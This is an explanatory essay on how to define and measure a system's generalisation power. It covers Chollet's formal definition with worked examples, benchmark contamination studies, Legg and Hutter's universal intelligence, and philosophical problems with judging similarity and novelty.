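# Generalisation Power: Defining and Measuring How Much Novelty a System Can Adapt To

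## What generalisation power means and why it is hard to measure

Generalisation power is a system's ability to handle tasks or situations that differ from those it has met before. The larger the difference it can handle, the greater its generalisation power. People have a good deal of it. Students can learn linear algebra, for example, though none of our distant ancestors needed it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to measure it in machines on its own, because ordinary test scores mix it with how much preparation a system has had. Whether anyone can do this is still an open question.

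Suppose two systems each answer 80 out of 100 school arithmetic problems correctly, but only one has practised on near-copies of the test. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives a real pair of near-copies from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The task is to add the father's and brother's present ages. In the practice problem, Diane is 16, and the same relations to two other people will hold when she turns 30. Doubling Diane's present age and adding half her future age gives the answer, 47. The same recipe gives the correct answer for Emil, 50. Both systems get the same mark for that answer, even if one has stored the recipe and only has to insert 19 and 24, while the other has to work out the relations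 from the text.

The effect of such practice can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which versions of one language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) were trained in different ways. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science tests. The version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the tests' own items averaged 53.3%. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, but on one of the mathematics tests it scored 37.5%, lower than the 44.5% scored by the version trained on the test items.

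One way to distinguish practice from adaptation is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had human annotators write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test, while the leading models of the time showed little change. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower but still solved over half of the new problems. Practice and adaptation can both contribute to a single score, so a measure has to capture degrees of generalisation rather than sort models into memorisers and reasoners.

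### Skill, and how developers can buy it

The two arithmetic systems have skill in common. Skill is how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can increase a system's skill without giving it any more generalisation power. One way is to give it priors, meaning relevant information about a task that the system holds before it starts to learn that task. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on chess knowledge and search methods that its engineers had built in. Unlike its engineers, the program could not have turned to another problem.

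Developers can also raise a system's skill by adding training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores the right action for every situation in its training data and treats a new situation as if it were the nearest stored one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the situations are points on a line of length 1, and each stored answer is correct for anything within 0.01 of it. Ten well-spaced entries then cover 20% of the line, and fifty cover all of it. The score rises from 20% to 100%, but each entry still works only for situations within 0.01 of it. In a video game, where developers can generate as many situations as they like, this method is enough to reach any level of skill.

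Chollet's practical example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top human players in a version of the game restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Language models have made it easier to raise a test score through training, since they can produce their own practice material. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the loop: a model generates tasks like those in a test, solves them, has a program check the answers, and then trains on the worked solutions, for millions of tasks if necessary. The foundation believes that this happened, by accident or by design, with its earlier grid puzzles. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number-to-colour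 code in its reasoning, although the prompt gave neither the code nor the name of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the model had seen the material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on it.

Skill is a better guide to generalisation power in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it through abilities that also serve for other things. That inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have supplied the skill directly. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page from the online companion to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an everyday example. Alice, new in town, memorises her routes to the shops and the office, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, and would then beat Beth on a driving test limited to those routes.

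In a 2024 interview with Chollet, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel questioned why anyone should insist on novelty. He argued that language models are trained on nearly everything, so a task that is new to a person may not be new to them. Chollet replied that no amount of training covers a world that keeps changing. Patel also said that people need years of drill before they can do algebra. Chollet agreed that reasoning builds on stored knowledge, but he distinguished retrieving a ready-made procedure from putting together a new one. In his 2019 paper, he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task, as specified, is all that one wants. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often a system in use will meet something its training did not cover, which cannot be determined from a high score on familiar tasks.

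### Generalisation error in machine learning

Machine learning already has an exact notion of generalisation, but it is narrower than generalisation power. The lecture slides of ML Foundations require, at a minimum, that a classifier do about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data. *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a model flexible enough to fit any labels can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than random guessing on other data. So researchers split their data, train on one part and test on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this split as the basis of benchmarks, the shared tests on which developers compete.

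Take 10,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. A developer trains a classifier on 8,000 of them and keeps 2,000 back. The classifier gets 80 of the training photographs wrong, or 1%, and 100 of the others, or 5%. The 5% is an estimate of its generalisation error, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. In symbols, for a classifier *f* and a source *D* of photographs *x* with correct labels *y*, the generalisation error is

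error(*f*, *D*) = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, when (*x*, *y*) comes from *D*.

The source *D* is part of the definition, so changing *D* changes the quantity being measured. The old estimate puts no limit on the new quantity unless one knows how the two sources are related. If most cats in the collection sit on sofas and most dogs stand on grass, a classifier that relies on the background and one that relies on the animal's shape could both have an error of 5%. The background classifier might still misclassify nearly all photographs of dogs on sofas, while the shape classifier performed about as well as before. The 5% also does not indicate whether either classifier could learn a new task, such as telling wolves from foxes.

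GSM1k, the counterpart to GSM8K, is also a same-source test, or nearly so. When Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. This similarity makes the comparison fair but limits what it can show. *ConStat* (2024) moves slightly further from the original test by comparing a model's score on it with its scores on reworded items, new items of the same kind, and a different benchmark. It treats contamination (the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data) as most severe when rewording alone removes the model's advantage. But even the different benchmark tests the same task.

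### Chollet's informal definition

Chollet drops the condition about the source and defines generalisation power informally as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". This definition does not specify who encountered the earlier situations, so he distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system itself has not encountered, regardless of what its developers built in. The cat-and-dog classifier's error on the 2,000 remaining photographs measures this kind. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. If an engineer studies a set of photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs, a fair test of those rules uses photographs the engineer has not seen.

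This difference can change how we judge a system. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The program had not practised on any puzzles, so by the system-centric standard every puzzle was new. But Evans knew what such puzzles looked like and had coded a method for solving them. Chollet thinks that in cases like this the developer has solved the problems. With language models, it is harder to tell which tasks are new, because nobody has read everything they learn from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a task may be unfamiliar to the user, or absent from the stated aims of training, and still closely resemble something in the training text.

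Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position shows none, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation is handling new examples from a known source after training on many examples from that source, as the cat-and-dog classifier does. Broad generalisation is handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. The only example he could name was biological intelligence, especially that of humans.

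In 2019 Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached broad generalisation. But in *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with some real ability to adapt, though they maintain that this ability still depends on how well training has covered the field in question. The degrees of generalisation are of limited help in judging how far a system generalises, because they have no numerical boundaries and a system's place among them depends on what one counts as a single task. For example, driving in a foreign city can be described as a new example of a known task or as a new task.

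### What a measure needs

Chollet concludes that an evaluation has to control for priors, experience and the difficulty of generalisation over a stated range of tasks. Experience here means the relevant new information about a task that a system receives while learning it. His formal definition is one attempt to control for all three. In practice, a measure based on performance needs four parts: an account of what the system already had, a distance between that and the new task, a test of adaptation, and a rule for combining results.

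It is difficult to get an accurate account of what a system had to work with. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* divides this into the knowledge the system brings to a task and the new information it picks up about the task, but outsiders can rarely inspect either and have to infer them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for prior knowledge by showing a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a standard mathematics test. The model completed the text of more than half of them correctly. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks in that programming benchmark, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Small omissions from the account matter too. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small models trained on data containing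 a single copy of the test did better than the researchers' scaling estimates predicted for unlimited training on clean data. It is uncertain whether the same holds for much larger models, because the largest in the study had 344 million parameters.

Even with a complete account of what a system has learned, we would still have to work out how far a new task is from it. *If Anyone Builds It* calls a mind more general the wider the range of environments and challenges it can cope with, but acknowledges having no way to quantify either. Test designers use substitutes. For *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small interactive games, the makers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If so, the games were probably too alike. This check gives a useful measure of the distance between two games, but it doesn't measure the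 distance from a game to what a particular model has learned.

A test of adaptation has to use tasks that the system cannot solve by retrieving a stored answer or procedure, and it has to fix how much help and practice the system gets along the way. A correct output alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because a system may produce it by recall or by working out a new rule. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) observes that scoring on the foundation's earlier grid puzzles ultimately depends on whether the output is right.

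The weight given to close and distant tasks can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system solves 90% of tasks close to its training and 10% of distant ones, while another solves 60% and 40%. On a test with three close tasks for every distant one, the first system scores 70% and the second 55%. With the proportions reversed, the first scores 30% and the second 45%. A single figure for generalisation power therefore depends on a choice about how much to weight each distance.

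An alternative is to judge the reasoning itself, for instance by checking whether each step follows from the one before, and to treat results as secondary. But *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) finds no consistent definition or metric for reasoning ability either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought together with the ability to apply it in new situations, which makes novelty part of the definition again.

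## Chollet's formal definition

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence quantifies each factor he wants an evaluation to control for. It scores a system by the skill it reaches over a range of tasks, gives more credit where generalising is harder, and divides by the relevant information the system had at the start or received in training. Chollet measures information by the length of computer programs so that all of these quantities are on one scale.

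### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic complexity of a string *s*, written H(*s*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *s* on a fixed reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program with a loop can print it. A long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records of that length.

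Relative complexity, written H(*s* | *t*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when given *t* as input. Suppose *t* is a record of a million coin flips and *s* is the same record backwards. A program that outputs *s* without *t* needs about a million bits, but a program given *t* only has to reverse it, which might take a few dozen bits. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information that *t* holds about *s*.

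Chollet treats a solution to a task as a program that takes in a situation and returns a response. Because programs are strings, he can ask how much information one program holds about another. He can then ask how much of a solution a system already had, how much its training supplied, and how much was still missing.

### Generalisation difficulty

In Chollet's set-up, a system trains on a series of situations, the curriculum, and then faces an evaluation. He compares two programs, neither of which the system itself has to produce. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the evaluation. TrainSol is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of the task, GD, is

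GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

If Sol takes 1,000 bits on its own and 400 bits given TrainSol, GD is 0.4. GD is 0 when TrainSol already passes the evaluation and 1 when TrainSol doesn't help. Chollet misleadingly describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity "explained" by TrainSol, which would be 0.6 in this example. The formula gives the fraction left unexplained, and the rest of his discussion is consistent with the formula.

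Chollet argues that the shortest program that fits the training data can fail later because it leaves out everything the training situations did not require, including information that would have helped with new ones. His example is a set of three labelled points on a line. With made-up numbers, suppose the points are 0, 6 and 9, labelled no, yes and yes. Many programming languages treat zero as "no" and every other number as "yes", so a program that simply returns its input gets all three right. A longer program stores the three points and gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour. If the true boundary is at 3, the short program gets 1 and 2 wrong, while the longer one gets them right. The gap between 0 and 6 in the training data was a clue to the boundary, but the short program did not use it.

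A shorter program can be better than a longer one. If the correct answer were yes for every number except 0, the short program would be right everywhere and nearest neighbours would fail at 1 and 2. GD therefore depends on the evaluation as well as the training data.

Legg and Hutter put more trust in short rules. They consider a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10, but the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives the first four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. In intelligence tests, 10 is the answer marked correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring the simplest hypothesis is part of intelligence. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, prefers the weakest rule to the shortest, where the weakest rule is the one that fits the largest number of possible decisions. For example,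 the rules of chess are weaker than a list of memorised games because they fit every game, not just those on the list. Bennett proves that weaker rules are more likely to carry over from a task to a larger task that contains it. But his proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and the number of decisions a rule fits depends on the vocabulary used to describe them.

So far, GD is the same for every system that trains on the same curriculum. Chollet's developer-aware version also gives the program free access to the system as it was before training, IS:

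developer-aware GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS) / H(Sol).

IS includes both what engineers wrote by hand and what a model learned before the task began. Evans hand-coded the solution method for ANALOGY, a 1960s puzzle program, so its developer-aware GD would have been close to 0.

### Priors, experience and the full formula

Chollet measures a system's priors for a task as the share of the solution's information that the system holds at the start:

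priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS)] / H(Sol).

Only information relevant to the task counts towards a system's priors. A chess program that also stores an encyclopaedia has no more priors for chess than one without it, unless the encyclopaedia shortens the description of a good chess program.

Experience is the relevant new information that training supplies. At each step *t*, the system is in some state IS*ₜ* and receives some data. Chollet works out how many bits these data take off the description of Sol, given what the system already holds, and adds up the steps:

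experience = sum over steps of [H(Sol | IS*ₜ*) − H(Sol | IS*ₜ*, data*ₜ*)] / H(Sol).

Irrelevant data and data that only repeat what the system already knows add nothing. But if the system receives useful information and fails to retain it, that information counts again the next time it appears.

For one task and one curriculum, the system's score is then

skill × GD / (priors + experience),

where GD is the developer-aware version. Different curricula can lead to the same skill, so Chollet weights each by its probability, counting only those that bring the system to the required level. He then multiplies the result by a value for the task and averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope. A system gets a high score if it becomes skilled at valued tasks that its starting state and the simplest training solution leave largely unsolved, and if it needs little information to do so.

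### Two systems on one task

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, illustrate the formula on the task above, where Sol has 1,000 bits, 400 of which are still missing once TrainSol is known. Both systems reach the required skill, which counts as 1. A's developers built in a lot of relevant knowledge, and B's developers built in very little. Both systems retain every relevant bit the first time they encounter it, and both end up with the solution.

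| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of Sol missing, given the initial system | 300 | 900 |
| Bits of Sol missing, given the initial system and TrainSol | 100 | 380 |
| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Developer-aware GD | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| GD / (priors + experience) | 0.1 | 0.38 |

The two systems would score equally on an ordinary skill test, but B scores almost four times as high as A under Chollet's formula. A's developers had supplied most of its skill in advance, and Chollet wanted a measure that corrects for this.

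The two lower rows of the table are identical because priors and experience add up to 1 for both systems. This is no accident of the chosen numbers. The derivation that follows is not in Chollet's paper, but it uses only his definitions. At the start, the system lacks H(Sol | IS) bits of the solution. Its next state depends only on its present state and the data it receives, so, leaving aside luck and a small constant at each step, it cannot gain more bits of the solution than the data supply. If it ends up holding the whole solution, the data must have supplied at least H(Sol | IS) bits in total. Experience is therefore at least H(Sol | IS) / H(Sol), which equals 1 minus priors. Any excess comes from relevant bits that the system received but did not retain, so

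priors + experience = 1 + wasted bits / H(Sol).

For a system that learns without waste, the denominator of Chollet's formula, priors plus experience, is therefore always 1, and its score on a task is skill times GD. Priors still lower the score, but they do so by lowering GD. If a developer moves 100 bits from the training data into the initial system, priors rise by 0.1 and experience falls by 0.1, so the sum stays the same. Dividing by the sum lowers the score only when a system learns wastefully, and even then the effect can be small. B would have to take in 3,700 relevant bits, about four times the 900 it lacks, before its ratio fell to A's 0.1.

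The derivation assumes that the system ends up with Sol, the shortest solution, but the evaluation requires only skill, which a system may reach with a very different program. Suppose B does this and its final state still lacks 500 bits of Sol. Without waste, its experience is then 0.4 and the sum is 0.5, so its ratio doubles to 0.76. B scores higher only because its solution has less in common with the shortest one, even though it has learned the task no better. This could matter in practice, since a trained neural network may store its solution in millions of numbers, and nobody knows how much of the shortest program they contain.

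If B ends up holding Sol, the 380 bits missing from both TrainSol and B's initial state must have come from the training data. In the three-point example, the clue to the boundary was also in the data but not in the shortest rule. GD therefore measures how far a solution lies from the simplest rule that fits the training situations, not how far it lies from everything those situations contain.

### Reach and efficiency

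Chollet's score combines reach, the largest difficulty a system can overcome, with efficiency, how little information it needs to do so. A system can have high reach but low efficiency, or the reverse. Suppose a scope has ten tasks, eight with a GD of 0.3 and two with a GD of 0.9, and that skill and value are 1 throughout. System C solves the eight easier tasks without waste and fails the other two, so it scores 0.24. System D solves all ten, but it wastes so much that priors and experience add up to 10 on every task, so it scores 0.042. D has a reach of 0.9 and C only 0.3, yet C's score is more than five times as high.

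The phrase "the amount of novelty a system can adapt to" most naturally refers to reach. By that reading, D has more generalisation power than C, although it learns much less efficiently. ARC Prize uses both reach and efficiency to define artificial general intelligence. It defines it as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, which it explains as the ability to adapt to problems that the system has not seen and its developers did not anticipate. A slow learner like D could adapt to such problems without matching human efficiency.

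Efficiency still matters, because a task stops being new to a system that has practised it enough. With unlimited practice, even a very poor generaliser would appear to have a long reach. A claim about reach therefore has to include how much experience the system was allowed. Computing power is different, because extra calculation brings in no new information about the task. Legg and Hutter argue that it should not affect how intelligent we take something to be. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they point out, we would not call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Chollet also leaves the amount of computation used out of his formula, though he lists it among possible additions.

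GD is also an awkward unit for reach because it is a fraction. A task with 100 bits missing out of 1,000 has the same GD as one with 5,000 missing out of 50,000, although the second requires fifty times as much new material. The number of missing bits seems a better measure of the amount of novelty. With either measure, a solved task sets only a lower limit on reach. On their shared task, A covered 100 missing bits and B covered 380, but A might also have covered 380 on a task for which it was less prepared. Finding out would require giving A harder tasks until it failed.

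### Computing the score

Nobody can measure this exactly, because no general method computes H. Running every program in order of length until one prints the right string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell in advance which ones will. The length in bits of any program found to print the string is an upper bound on H, but a shorter program may always remain undiscovered.

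In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a logician and his former student about Chollet's paper, Gurevich (2024) adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed margin of H. If one stayed within *N* bits, subtracting *N* from its output would give a computable lower limit on H for every string, and this limit would rise without bound as strings became more complex. A short program could then search for a string whose lower limit was at least a billion bits and print the first one it found. The string's shortest program would therefore be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the limit.

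Upper limits on the two program lengths are of little help in estimating GD, because GD is a ratio. Suppose the shortest programs found so far give 400 bits for the numerator and 1,000 for the denominator, so that GD appears to be 0.4. If the true lengths were 50 and 900, GD would be about 0.06, and if they were 390 and 500, it would be 0.78. Researchers who want numbers have to use computable substitutes, and Chollet gave no GD figures for the puzzles he published with the definition.

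The choice of reference machine causes a separate problem. A universal machine can run a program written for another if a translator is added to the front of the program. As Legg and Hutter explain, switching machines therefore changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of the translator. This result, the invariance theorem, makes the choice of machine unimportant for very long strings.

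The choice of machine matters more when GD is a ratio between the lengths of short programs. Suppose two machines can disagree by up to 200 bits about any length. For the task with lengths of 400 and 1,000 bits on the first machine, GD on the second could be anywhere from 0.17 (200/1,200) to 0.75 (600/800). If the lengths were 400,000 and 1,000,000 bits, GD would stay between 0.3997 and 0.4003. In the three-point example, the whole solution fits into a few characters, so its GD would depend almost entirely on the machine. A 200-bit difference is modest, since it equals only 25 characters of ordinary text, and a translator between two programming languages is usually much longer.

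Gurevich gives a more extreme case, in which the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, so GD is 0.01. In a second language that adds a million bits to both, GD is almost 1. He shows that gaps of any size are possible by giving a language a short command that prints one particular long random string. The student in the dialogue objects that one could settle on a language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. Nobody would choose a language that makes every program a million bits longer, so his example is a weaker objection to sensible uses of the definition than the 200-bit case.

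### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's own definition, published twelve years before Chollet's, shows how much worse the problem can get. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards, with total reward capped at 1. Its universal intelligence is

sum over all computable environments of 2^(−complexity of the environment) × expected total reward.

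Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low because it does well at chess, a fairly complex environment, and poorly in nearly all others. They think even an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation would score higher.

This definition has no term for priors. It does reward fast learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that in a version where later rewards count for less, an ordinary program can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score. The program stores the best possible agent's early actions in a lookup table, which only has to be long enough that the remaining rewards barely affect the score. The program's skill would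 be built in, which is what Chollet's account of priors is meant to expose.

The best possible agent in this theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's results show that the effect can be large without such a restriction. For example, if AIXI's first action in some environment leads to zero reward forever, while every other first action leads to full reward forever, one can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different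 action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

A bad choice of reference machine can also make the agent itself perform badly. For any policy that a computer can carry out, Leike and Hutter build a version of AIXI that expects zero reward forever if it departs from that policy. This AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. For any such policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine also puts the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

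Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural but know of no accepted test of naturalness. One proposed test requires short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. For a machine that ties AIXI to a policy until the expected reward falls to 0.001, they calculate that ten bits are enough to translate in one direction. The translator's length in the other direction depends partly on the policy's complexity, so a simple policy adds little. They also note that the requirement only moves the problem to choosing the standard machine.

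Bennett suggests that Chollet's measure, like AIXI's performance, is subjective because it rests on algorithmic complexity. For GD, this goes too far when solutions are long, because the invariance theorem limits the change in both halves of the fraction enough to keep the ratio nearly constant. No such theorem holds for universal intelligence. Chollet's full score does depend on people's choices in another way, because someone has to decide which tasks are in the scope and how much each is worth. A researcher who cares about housework and one who cares about board games could rank the same two robots differently even if they agreed on all the evidence.

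Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid choosing tasks and values by including every computable environment. But a sum over infinitely many environments needs weights, and these depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet's list of tasks and values is easier to inspect and dispute than a reference machine, which I think is an advantage when comparing real systems.

### Usefulness as the standard

Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful one, not as the only true one. He means it to direct research towards systems that learn new skills and away from systems whose developers supplied the skills in advance. On this view, the definition can be worthwhile even if nobody ever computes a score from it.

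Gurevich still finds the formal part unconvincing. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it, and he thinks algorithmic complexity is more an inspiration for the paper than its foundation. He likes the underlying idea that learning new skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. He also asked Leslie Valiant about Chollet's approach. Valiant is a computer scientist who has proposed his own formal model, educability, of the cognitive abilities that set humans apart. He replied that Chollet has a model too, but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant thinks the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad for any model to fit it well.

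Newer definitions meet the same complaint. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses algorithmic complexity, to judge whether a system's correct outputs are new or only rephrase one another. It responds to the charge that it merely redefines intelligence by saying that the critic is assuming some "real" intelligence that the definition has missed. That may be a fair answer to someone who insists on the ordinary meaning of the word, but it doesn't answer Valiant's question.

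The definition can be useful even though it cannot be computed, because it gives people grounds for saying that a test has failed. Legg and Hutter defend their own definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence have no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a limited set of statistical tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. The same problem could arise if researchers defined generalisation power as a score on one fixed test, because developers could prepare for that test.

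That defence works only if the ideal is connected to some practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that universal intelligence is unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents. Legg and Hutter had earlier suggested working around this by generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting an agent's results by each program's length. Chollet's definition is harder to approximate this way because a tester would also need estimates of what the system knew beforehand.

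Valiant's question is easier to answer for generalisation power than for intelligence as a whole. The phenomenon is that two systems can reach the same skill on a task even if one had most of the solution beforehand. Chollet's priors and developer-aware generalisation difficulty both describe that difference, and reporting them separately would be more informative than combining them into one score.

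## What makes a task new, and for whom

Measuring generalisation power requires a way to judge how new a task is. A task can be new under one description and familiar under another, and it can be new to a system but not to the people who built it. Anyone measuring novelty must therefore first specify how the task is described and to whom it is new.

### Similarity depends on the description

A new task is one that is unlike earlier tasks, so any problem with similarity is also a problem with novelty. *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, by the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". It examines seven uses that philosophers had made of similarity and argues that all of them fail. One was to decide whether someone has done the same thing twice. If a dancer swats a fly and a friend says "do that again", the dancer can reasonably ask whether to swat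 another fly or repeat the movement. Another use was to justify predictions. Points on a graph that lie on a straight line also lie on countless curves, so the next point will resemble the earlier ones in some way wherever it falls. Goodman was therefore sure that the future would be like the past in some respect, but he couldn't say which.

Which similarities matter depends on who is comparing and why. Goodman, whose essay appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

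Counting shared properties doesn't avoid this problem, because it gives every pair of things the same score. Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it makes an ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Take three tasks: the two GSM8K problems about the ages of Diane and Emil, which the same recipe solves, and a chess puzzle. There are seven ways to pick one or more of these tasks, and for each there is a description that fits only the tasks picked. Any two tasks therefore share two descriptions, the one that fits only that pair and the one that fits all three.

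| Property | Diane | Emil | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is about ages | yes | yes | no |
| Does not mention Emil | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions Emil or is not about ages | no | yes | yes |
| Is about ages and does not mention Emil | yes | no | no |
| Mentions Emil | no | yes | no |
| Is not about ages | no | no | yes |
| Is a task | yes | yes | yes |

Diane's problem shares two properties with Emil's and two with the chess puzzle. Among any *n* objects, each pair shares 2^(*n*−2) properties out of 2^*n* − 1, so with ten tasks every pair would share 256 out of 1,023. By this count, Emil's problem would be exactly as new as the chess puzzle to a system that had practised on Diane's.

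The obvious objection is that "mentions Emil or is not about ages" is not a real property. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* finds that it is hard to exclude such contrived properties without losing too much. One influential theory admits no negative or either-or properties, but Blumson argues that it leaves each thing with at most one property, so any two different things would have nothing in common. He prefers to keep all properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. If "is about ages" counts 10 and every other property counts 1, Diane's problem scores 11 with Emil's and 2 with the chess puzzle. If "does not mention Emil" counts 10 instead, the scores swap. Goodman had already objected to weighting by importance, because importance changes with context and interest.

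In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) groups his ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. In the puzzle, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. If a miner digs up a green emerald after that date, it will be another familiar case to someone who sorts stones by green and blue, but the first exception to someone who sorts them by grue.

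Goodman's comparison of similarity with motion suggests a partial way out. A claim that something moves is incomplete until we say what it moves relative to, which physicists do by naming a frame of reference. He thinks similarity is worse off, because once we name the property that two things share, the word "similar" adds nothing. But a measure of novelty does not need that word. If a tester says that a task needs a rule that none of the training problems used, we know what is new about it. Testers can therefore define novelty relative to a stated list of features, or of priors that the task takes for granted.

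A tester could still abuse the choice of list by picking features that make a rival's successes look routine. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the list before anyone sees the results. They can also use people, or systems other than the one under test, to check that practice on one task does not help with tasks that count as distant under the list.

### Averages over every possible task

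With a list of features, we still have to choose which tasks to test. If we included every possible task, no learner would be better than any other. This follows from the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s.

The earlier example of three labelled points on a line shows why. There, the short program would label 1 and 2 yes, while nearest neighbour would label both no. There are four possible pairs of true labels for 1 and 2:

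| True labels of 1 and 2 | Short program | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 right | 0 right |
| yes, no | 1 right | 1 right |
| no, yes | 1 right | 1 right |
| no, no | 0 right | 2 right |

Both programs average one right answer out of two. So would any other method, including tossing a coin.

The result assumes that the test counts only cases the learner has not seen, and that every way of labelling those cases gets equal weight. Together, these assumptions mean that the training data carry no information about the unseen cases, so a good learner has nothing to exploit. Nearly all the tasks in such an average have no pattern. For 100 cases with yes-or-no labels there are 2^100 possible labellings, and fewer than 2^80 of them, or less than one in a million, can have a description shorter than 80 bits.

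The tasks people face are shaped by the particular physical laws of our universe, so they are not an even sample of all conceivable tasks. This is part of Chollet's reason for restricting his measure to tasks relevant to humans. He also argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point left. If humans are general only within a range, it makes little sense to demand that a measure using them as its reference cover a wider one.

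Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems in another way, by giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. Under Chollet's restriction to tasks "relevant to humans", a system would get no credit for adapting superbly to problems no human ever works on. That scope is also vague until someone lists the tasks.

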